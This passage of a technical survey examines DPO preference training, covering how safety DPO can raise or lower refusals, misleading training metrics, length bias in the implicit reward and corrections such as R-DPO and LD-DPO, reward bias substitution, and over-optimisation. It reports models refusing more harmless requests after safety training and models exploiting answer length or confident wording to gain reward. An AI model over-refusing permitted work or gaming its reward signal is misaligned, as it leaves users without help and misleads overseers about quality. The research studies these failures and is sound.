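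The broadest counter-evidence comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa, who trained models from eight families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. They fine-tuned base models on general instructions (SFT), then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. DPO made the models much less likely to give unsafe answers to malicious prompts from four benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench, even though the chosen responses in the Gemma 2 run lost a lot of probability. The models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers after DPO.

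These models were not already safe when DPO began, and other models had written the responses in the pairs. Either difference could explain why the result is the reverse of the one in Razin and colleagues' experiment. A smaller study suggests that a safe starting point is not enough to cause the failure. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to a model that SFT had already made safe, using preference pairs created for the purpose:

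| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, BeaverTails | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe responses, WildChat | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| Safe responses under jailbreak attempts, StrongREJECT | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 91.8% | 80.7% |

The harm again came from refusing too much. Both studies fit the pair-composition explanation if their pairs mostly contrasted safe responses with unsafe ones, but neither tested it by varying the share of same-type pairs.

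Released models show the same tendency on quite different prompts. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on questions about culture and found that refusals of the most sensitive questions rose at each stage, from base model to SFT to DPO to the final instruction-tuned version. This evidence is weaker because developers mix many kinds of data in each stage and are unlikely to release a checkpoint that has visibly lost its safety training.

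Some current recipes would also hide the failure. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a DPO loss with an SFT term and found that the term largely prevented the chosen responses from losing probability. Its experiments all included the term, so they can't show whether displacement would have occurred without it.

This evidence suggests that the fall in refusals comes from a particular kind of dataset, not from a general effect of DPO on safety. Such a dataset is easy to create by accident because sampling from a safe model produces one by default.

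### What the training curves hide

Razin and colleagues chose the learning rate to make the loss fall, so the run would have looked successful to a developer watching the loss. The average reward margin must have risen too, because DPO's loss is a convex function of the margin, and the average loss can fall below its starting value only if the average margin rises above its starting value of zero.

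With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell to about −5.9 for Gemma and −4.8 for Llama. It also fell in the filtered runs, to −4.6 and −2.8 respectively, even though refusals became more common there. A strongly negative chosen reward is therefore a good reason to inspect a model's responses, but it does not show whether they have become less safe.

A rising chosen reward can also be misleading. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe trying to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse. Each training pair had a good refusal as the chosen response and a harmful response written by the model as the rejected one. After 153 steps, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03 and a chosen reward of +0.85. Yet it refused none of 16 held-out unsafe requests and complied with all four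 of the training prompts the researchers tried.

The chosen refusals had gained probability, so this was not displacement. At β = 0.1, a reward of 0.85 means that a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times more probable. But if a refusal had a log probability of −60 before training, a gain of 8.5 nats still leaves it far too improbable to appear. Menezes and colleagues explain that the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on which token it picks first when it generates freely. They later got the refusals they wanted through SFT on safety examples, which brought the next version of the model to 97.2% on 218 held-out prompts.

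*More is Less* (2025) found a similar gap between training curves and resistance to jailbreak attacks. When the pairs combined a model's own responses with ones from other sources, the loss fell quickly but safety was poor. Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses worked better. The study suggests that mixed sources let the model tell the responses apart by superficial patterns, without learning what makes one of them safe.

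This seems to conflict with the success of Razin and colleagues' gold pairs, which all came from outside sources. Those pairs may have worked because many models wrote the gold responses, so style was a less reliable sign of which response was the refusal. Both results fit the view that the two responses should differ in whether they refuse but be similar in most other ways. The CHES score measures only overall similarity, so a difference in style could also produce a low score.

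### Measuring refusals directly

Counting the refusals in each pair before training would have shown that the model could learn nothing from most of the dataset about whether to refuse. The judge's labels already contained the information needed for this count.

The most direct check during training is to have the model answer unsafe prompts at each checkpoint and count the refusals. The 65 or so test prompts in Razin and colleagues' experiment would have been enough to detect the fall in Llama's refusal rate, which was about 41 percentage points. With one response per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two refusal rates is about 8 points. Sixteen prompts, as in the Manacá experiment, can reveal a complete failure but not a moderate change.

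Sampling one response per prompt can still overstate how reliably a model refuses, which matters when an attacker can repeat a request. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO with 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse requests that look harmless but lead them to misuse software tools. After training, the average refusal rate over repeated samples was 3.8 times the strict rate, which counts only prompts the model refuses every time. At that ratio, a model with an average refusal rate of 40% would consistently refuse only about 10% of the prompts.

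Automated refusal counts and safety scores also need checking. Menezes and colleagues used a simple rule that marked six of their final model's 218 responses as non-refusals, but four of the six were refusals in unexpected wording. On another test, their language-model judge declined to score two of six safety items, whatever the response, and the average score silently excluded those items.

Interpreting refusal rates also requires checking how the model responds to harmless prompts and how good its answers are. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's runs with Llama 3.1, DPO at β = 0.01 damaged the model's writing so badly that the rate of unsafe answers no longer measured safety.

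## How the implicit reward favours long answers

DPO often makes a model's answers longer, sometimes much longer than the responses in its training data. One cause is that the implicit reward sums a contribution from every token, so small shifts per token add up to a larger total in a longer answer. Preference labels also contribute, because people and AI judges tend to choose the longer of two responses.

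### A sum over tokens

The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose training raises the log probability of each token by 0.02 nats on average, enough to raise a token's probability from 37% to 37.7%. At β = 0.1, the reward rises by 0.4 for a 200-token answer and by 0.8 for a 400-token answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% preference for the longer answer.

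Because the implicit reward is summed over tokens, a longer answer magnifies per-token shifts in either direction. If every token loses 0.02 nats, a 40-token answer loses 0.8 nats and a 20-token answer loses 0.4, so the implicit reward favours the shorter answer. The preference pairs determine whether the reward favours longer or shorter answers.

A model can't make every token more probable, but by stopping less often it can make every token in an answer more probable except the stop at the end. Suppose it has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, which gives an average length of about 100 tokens. If training halves that chance, the average length doubles. Each token that continues the answer gains 0.005 nats, while the stop loses 0.69 nats. A 400-token answer therefore gains 1.3 nats, and a 100-token answer loses 0.2. This change widens the margin on every pair whose chosen response is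 the longer one.

### Labels that favour length

Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that human annotators tend to pick the longer response, and that language-model judges do too, though not in the same way. In one study they cite, Findeis and colleagues (2025) had an AI annotator apply a rule that favours longer responses, and its choices matched 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers. If the longer response wins 57% of comparisons, the corresponding implicit reward margin is about 0.28, which at β = 0.1 is a log-ratio difference of 2.8 nats.

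Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. A correction that removes all reward for length therefore also removes some reward for content.

### Growth beyond the training data

The labels alone don't explain how much longer the answers become. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets with human labels. In HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens, only 5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 75.7. In TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, the chosen responses averaged 37.9 tokens, only 8% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 35.2.

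After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as the responses in the training data, and many fell outside the usual range of lengths there. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. On HH with β = 0.1, the answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch.

Answer length has changed less in other models. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, and its average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 326 to 393 tokens. The average for Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 373 to 437 tokens on the same benchmark but fell from 359 to 321 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Answers often get longer, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model and the prompts.

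### How closely reward follows length

Park and colleagues also measured how well length predicts the implicit reward. The correlation was weak or absent on the training responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that DPO exploits length on out-of-distribution responses, much as reinforcement learning exploits errors in a separate reward model.

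Part of this correlation may arise simply because the reward is a sum over tokens. When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the expected log ratio is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Once the model has moved from its reference, reward therefore tends to accumulate with length on its own answers, whether or not it has learned to favour long ones. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token produces exactly the rewards of 0.4 and 0.8 in the example above. On answers sampled from the reference model, the expected log ratio has the opposite sign. The training responses match neither model exactly, which may be why length predicts their reward so poorly. The doubling in answer length is stronger evidence of exploitation than the correlation is.

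In their study of scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model and checkpoint, they sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

where γ is the average gain per token and ε is the part that length does not explain. Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the other two. At every size, it also explained more when a tighter KL budget kept the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies more on simple features such as length.

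The comparison uses $R^2$, the share of variance that length explains, not the slope γ. Log ratios vary little in a model that has barely moved from its reference, so length can explain a large share of that small variance. A higher $R^2$ under a tight budget therefore doesn't mean that the budget produces longer answers. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the largest β gave the shortest answers.

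### A length penalty in the loss

Park and colleagues propose R-DPO, which subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The steps that led to DPO give the new optimum,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

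and solving for the reward adds a length term to the earlier formula:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels within a pair, as before, and leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

When the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, the length difference adds to the margin in the loss, so the pair gets a smaller gradient weight. With α = 0.01, a value used for HH, a difference of 50 tokens adds 0.5 to the margin and lowers the weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. At the optimum with β = 0.1, each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.1 nats, so 50 extra tokens make the answer about 150 times less probable than its reward alone would.

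The penalty kept answers close to the SFT model's length. To see its effect on quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the chosen responses in the dataset. Penalised models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those from unpenalised models with β = 0.5, but the penalised models' win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR.

That comparison changes both β and the penalty, and the models with a small β also moved further from the reference. At equal β, the benefit mostly disappears. Park and colleagues report a mild improvement on HH and a slight decrease on TL;DR, neither statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues dispute this for TL;DR at β = 0.05, where the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% and 44% under the two penalties. With 256 answers per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points,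 which supports Lamparth and colleagues. However, GPT-4's bias towards long answers could explain some of the fall, and each setting is a single training run.

The penalty did better in a longer, two-epoch run on HH. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, while the penalised model kept improving and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rates more highly, and then fails to learn subtler aspects of quality.

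### Giving the extra tokens less weight

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the loss itself. They differentiate it with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and obtain

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}$$

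A longer response usually has a lower probability and so a larger derivative. This suggests that DPO mainly promotes the chosen response when it is longer, and mainly suppresses the rejected response when that one is longer. Suppressing a long response does not necessarily teach the model to be brief.

The formula is correct, but the inference doesn't follow, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the response probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probabilities therefore cancel, and the two log-probability gradients receive the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Length still affects the update because each log-probability gradient is a sum over tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms.

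Their remedy, LD-DPO, doesn't depend on that argument. Let $\ell$ be the length of the shorter response in the pair. LD-DPO counts the first $\ell$ tokens of each response in full and multiplies the log probabilities of any later tokens by a number α between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α in R-DPO:

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le \ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha\sum_{t > \ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

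With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO. In the example with 200 and 400 tokens, α = 0.5 makes the longer answer count as 300 tokens, so its reward is 0.6 instead of 0.8, provided the reference model's probabilities are weighted the same way. The method assumes that the tokens beyond the shorter response's length are more verbose and less substantive. A long answer that puts its conclusion at the end would violate that assumption.

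An ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fits the token-sum account better than Liu and colleagues' explanation that longer chosen responses are the main cause. Ordinary DPO gave answers of 393 tokens on AlpacaEval 2. Answers fell to 352 tokens when the weights were reduced only in chosen responses, 351 when they were reduced only in rejected responses, and 308 when they were reduced in both. If longer chosen responses were the main cause, the change to chosen responses should have shortened answers much more than the change to rejected ones.

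### Averaging over tokens

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, goes further and replaces the sum with an average. It also drops the reference model, so its reward is

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Two answers with the same average log probability per token get the same reward, whatever their lengths. Using this average as the reward assumes that it fairly measures a whole answer. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so repetition can raise an answer's average, and averaging is therefore not fully neutral towards length. Without a reference model, nothing in the loss ties the trained model to its starting point either.

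Developers can average the log-ratio over an answer's tokens and still keep the reference model, as Xu and colleagues did in 2026 in the offline stage of Apertus 1.5. With their β of 25, an average log-ratio of 0.02 nats per token gives a reward of 0.5 whether the answer has 200 tokens or 400.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on six models in 2024. The table shows two of them on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. SamPO, another variant, down-samples the per-token terms to remove the effect of length.

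| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: win rate | Tokens | Qwen2-7B-Instruct: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 38.3% | 326 | 34.1% | 373 |
| DPO | 40.2% | 393 | 35.6% | 437 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 318 | 38.9% | 365 |
| SimPO | 39.1% | 374 | 35.1% | 430 |
| SamPO | 40.8% | 368 | 37.1% | 399 |
| LD-DPO | 44.0% | 308 | 40.9% | 356 |

LD-DPO and SamPO beat DPO on this measure in all six models, R-DPO in four and SimPO in three. On MT-Bench, R-DPO scored below DPO in five of the six. The comparison probably favours LD-DPO, because its paper reports trying ten values of α for LD-DPO but lists only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. The adjusted win rate also depends on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case where one model's score moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

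### What a length correction leaves in place

A length penalty can shorten answers without removing the underlying problem. Lamparth and colleagues report that in the R-DPO experiments, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on the models' own answers in 11 of 12 penalised settings. Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter model and found that it still over-optimised. When the model stayed close to its reference, the penalised version had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO, although it did better once they corrected for length.

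This is unsurprising given the form of the losses. R-DPO shifts each margin by a constant, so the loss on a pair with a single label still keeps falling as the margin grows. LD-DPO and SimPO change how much each token counts. All three losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the chosen response can still lose probability.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues argue that when developers remove one bias from a reward, optimisation often shifts to a correlated one, which they call reward bias substitution. This is likely to happen with length and confidence. When a model is unsure of an answer, it often adds qualifications, which make the answer longer. A length penalty favours removing them, and reward models also tend to score confident wording higher.

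The mathematics is simple in a special case that they use for a proof. Suppose an answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. They vary across the reference model's answers as a joint normal distribution with unit variances, and the reward is their sum. Only quality has real value. Removing length from the reward changes the average confidence and quality of the optimal model's answers by

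$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. If the reference model's confident answers tend to be short, $\rho_{LC}$ is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its longer answers tend to be better, $\rho_{LQ}$ is positive and the correction lowers quality.

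Both correlations are across the reference model's answers, but developers usually test a reward on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference models for which the reward, the correction and every result on the fixed set are identical. The correction improves quality for two of them and lowers it for the other two. Even a developer who knew the true quality of every response in the fixed set could not tell whether the correction would improve quality or lower it.

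Their main experiment used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, not DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. Then they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions to which the models gave free-form answers with a stated confidence.

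| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the largest penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA widened from 24 to 43 points. Training without a penalty left both confidence and accuracy close to their values in the original model, so the penalty caused the change. The correction would have looked successful to a developer who checked only length and MMLU.

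It is less certain that the change is a substitution. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15 points, and the confidence interval for accuracy at the largest penalty ran from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the answers these models wrote, or whether the penalised models declined to answer more often. Training without a penalty had also raised the average length only from 192 to 204 tokens, so there was little excess to correct. The result shows that a length penalty can do serious damage, but an overly strong penalty could do that without any shift to confidence.

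A second experiment tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But the reward models only choose among answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The adjusted win rate improved for two reward models and worsened for two. The other correction weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four.

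For DPO, the argument is mostly theoretical so far. At its ideal optimum, R-DPO gives the same model as a fixed length penalty on the implicit reward, so the argument about correlated features applies to it too. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, several of them variants of DPO, and found that none had measured enough to rule out substitution and that five showed quality falling in at least one setting. They recommend sampling answers from the model before and after a correction and comparing confidence, accuracy and agreement with the user's opinions as well as length. They also advise repeating the comparison with at least two reference models, because the outcome depends on which one is used.

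## What the implicit reward says about quality

Length is only one reason the implicit reward can rise without a matching gain in quality. In their study of scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues measured the overall relationship between reward and quality by comparing how far preference training had moved a model from the reference with how often a judge preferred its answers. Win rates rose at first, then fell as the models moved further away, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

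### Quality rises, then falls

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. After SFT on the same dataset, each size of model was trained on the preference pairs for one epoch with every combination of three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, which makes 63 configurations. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

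For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. Runs with a small β, which lets the model move far from the reference, did best after only about a quarter of the epoch, or about 180 updates. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those. After the peak, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept rising.

With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single checkpoint is weak evidence. But the hump recurred across losses and model sizes, and Rafailov and colleagues found it again with DPO and SLiC when they used a different model (Gemma 2 2B) and different data (the HH conversations).

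At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from its reference than the larger models, won fewer comparisons and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO was the most stable loss. It kept the KL divergence lower, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation.

IPO's fixed target margin probably helps, but SLiC also limits how far it pushes the two responses in a pair apart, and SLiC's results were about as bad as DPO's. IPO may do better because it also reduces margins that exceed the target.

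### The fitted curve

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a formula to over-optimisation in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues found that it also describes direct alignment methods, with the win rate in place of true reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, so this β is not the coefficient in the DPO loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The shape around the peak is then the same whatever the constants:

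| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

If the formula holds, a developer who overshoots the best KL divergence by a factor of two loses little, but one who overshoots it by a factor of seven loses the whole gain. The best value is hard to find because it depends on the fitted constants, which vary with the model and the data.

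The evidence for a hump-shaped curve is stronger than the evidence for this formula. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The formula also gives zero at $d = 0$, which makes sense for a gain in reward but not for a win rate, since a model already wins some comparisons before preference training. For win rates, the formula needs an offset or holds only away from $d = 0$.

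### Likelihood, accuracy and loss as guides

Developers rarely have a trusted judge to evaluate the model throughout training, so they track metrics that are easier to compute. Rafailov and colleagues compared three of these metrics with the win rate.

The first was the fall in the probability of held-out chosen responses. The win rate again formed a hump when plotted against this fall, with moderate falls accompanying better summaries and larger falls accompanying worse ones. They conclude that falling likelihood is not necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement. The data support the first claim, but the second is weaker. After SFT on the chosen responses, the average chosen reward approximates a negative KL divergence, so almost any movement away from the reference lowers it, whether or not the movement is useful. A developer therefore can't tell from a negative chosen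 reward which side of the peak a model is on.

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Under DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared within each model size. The preference loss did not predict the win rate any better.

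Noise may explain some of the missing correlation, because accuracy on a few hundred pairs also has a standard error of about 3 points. That much noise could hide a modest relationship but is unlikely to hide a strong one. There is also good reason to expect a weak relationship, because accuracy depends only on how two existing responses are ranked, while the win rate depends on what the model writes. Preference training can move a lot of probability to responses outside the data without changing that ranking.

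### Searching harder for likely answers

The implicit reward can still carry information about quality. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) introduces two errors into a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation, changing an offer of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. A DPO model's implicit reward for each token changed at the incorrect words and barely changed elsewhere. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that DPO can learn from labels on whole responses which words made the difference.

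They also used beam search to test the effect of optimizing this reward harder without further training. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers at every step and extends each one, instead of drawing one token at a time. In an optimal DPO model, an answer's probability depends on both its reward and its probability under the reference model, so searching for likely answers also favors answers with high reward.

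The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on TL;DR with three values of β, and GPT-4 judged summaries of 256 held-out posts. Searching with five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

The weights were the same in every search, so extra training can't explain this decline. Mild selection for likely answers found better ones, but stronger selection found answers whose probability overstated their quality. However, a trained model is not exactly the optimum, so the search only approximates a search for reward. Running the same search on the model before DPO would have shown how much of the decline was due to preference training.

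### A good margin with the wrong ranking

The implicit reward compares the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's, but developers sample from the trained model alone. A pair can have a large positive margin while the trained model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training changes these to −118 and −110. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −1, so the margin is 1.2, but the rejected response is still about 3,000 times as probable as the chosen one. This pair is correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

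*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports the ranking accuracy of four released models on validation pairs from AlpacaFarm. The first two models were trained with DPO, and the other two come from Google and Meta. The "ideal" columns give the median accuracy, over several values of β, of a model that reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Ranking accuracy, per token | Ideal, per token |
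|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The results below 50% partly reflect length, since chosen responses are usually longer and so have a lower total probability. With log probabilities averaged per token, the models do slightly better than chance.

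The ideal figures also need caution. When all raters agree, the optimal margin is infinite, so the researchers replaced 100% agreement with a slightly lower figure. These pairs then receive margins far larger than a handful of raters can justify, which partly explains the ideal model's accuracy.

The more strongly the reference model favours the rejected response, the harder the pair is to correct. If it favours that response by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin exceeds $\beta c$. At β = 0.1, a lead of 20 nats requires a margin above 2 and a loss below 0.127. A lead of 50 nats requires a margin above 5 and a loss below 0.0067.

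Ordinary training rarely gets that far. The same study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the HH data and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

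A model that ranks a pair of responses wrongly can still write good answers. It is usually very unlikely to write either response in the pair, so their order is weak evidence about the quality of the answers it does write. The study does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It found that during DPO on Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were close to their starting values, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. GPT-4 judged the win rate on 500 responses to training prompts.

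The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point. A developer who selects the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a common precaution against overfitting, could therefore end up with one saved after quality had peaked.

### When the reference favours the rejected response

A perfectly trained model can also rank a pair wrongly. At the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1, an 80% preference for the chosen response shifts the log-probability gap between the two responses by only 14 nats from the reference model's value. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats, the optimum still favours it by 6.

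*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* bases its argument on such pairs. It defines an "undesirable solution space" of models that favour the chosen response more than the reference does but still assign the rejected one a higher probability. DPO can keep lowering its loss throughout this region, and the gradient weakens as the margin grows. In the example, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12 at the point where the ranking would flip.

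The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair correctly, but its own formulas don't support this. With enough labels to reveal the true 80%, and a model that can represent any distribution, the DPO loss is lowest at the same $\delta$ as the RLHF optimum, so both methods leave the rejected response 6 nats ahead. The paper accepts this result for RLHF and calls it the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Its objection is really to that trade-off, so it applies to both methods.

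The methods do differ when each pair has only one label, because DPO's margin then has no finite optimum. With enough training, the margin will pass 2 and correct the ranking. But a margin above 2 implies that more than 88% of judges agree, when only 80% do. For this pair, the model can learn the right order only through reward inflation.

In a second argument, the paper treats DPO as a margin-ranking loss, which stops penalising a pair once its score gap reaches a target. As β goes to infinity, the DPO loss divided by β approaches $\max(0, \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\theta)$. The target is then the reference model's gap, which is negative when the reference favours the rejected response, and any improvement on the reference brings this limiting loss to zero. At the much smaller β values common in practice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows well past the target.

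The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization, requires a larger margin from each pair. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 28.9% with DPO to 32.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.6%. Both benchmarks score answers that the model writes, so they don't show that better rankings caused the gains.

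### A correct margin and a worse model

Quality can decline even when the margin matches the labels exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves this with an example of one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising the probability of the first response always lowers the probability of the second, which is the best.

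Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses. Their rewards differ by 1, so 73% of labels favour the first. The margin for this pair is βθ, and the DPO loss is lowest when that equals 1. The paper's proof assumes a large β, but the numbers are easiest to see at β = 1:

| Model | First response (reward 2) | Second response (reward 3) | Third response (reward 1) | Average reward |
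|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO optimum | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF optimum with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO fitted its main pair perfectly, with no inflation, but made the model worse than it was before training. RLHF improves the same one-parameter model because it averages the reward over all the responses the model might give, whereas DPO weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have raised the probability of the best response.

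The problem in this example arises because the model can't represent the true rewards. Scarce data and poor tuning can't explain it, since the example assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. A language model with billions of parameters is much more flexible, but it still can't set the probability of every response independently. The example doesn't show how large the effect would be in such a model.

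The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response to account for what the model can't represent. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects reported. The gains fit the paper's diagnosis, but the offsets also change how strongly each pair influences training, which could help for other reasons.

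### Implicit and explicit reward models on new data

An explicit reward model is trained separately, but it can use the same pairs and the same loss. Comparing it with the implicit reward shows whether the implicit reward is unusually unreliable or any reward learned from pairs has the same weakness.

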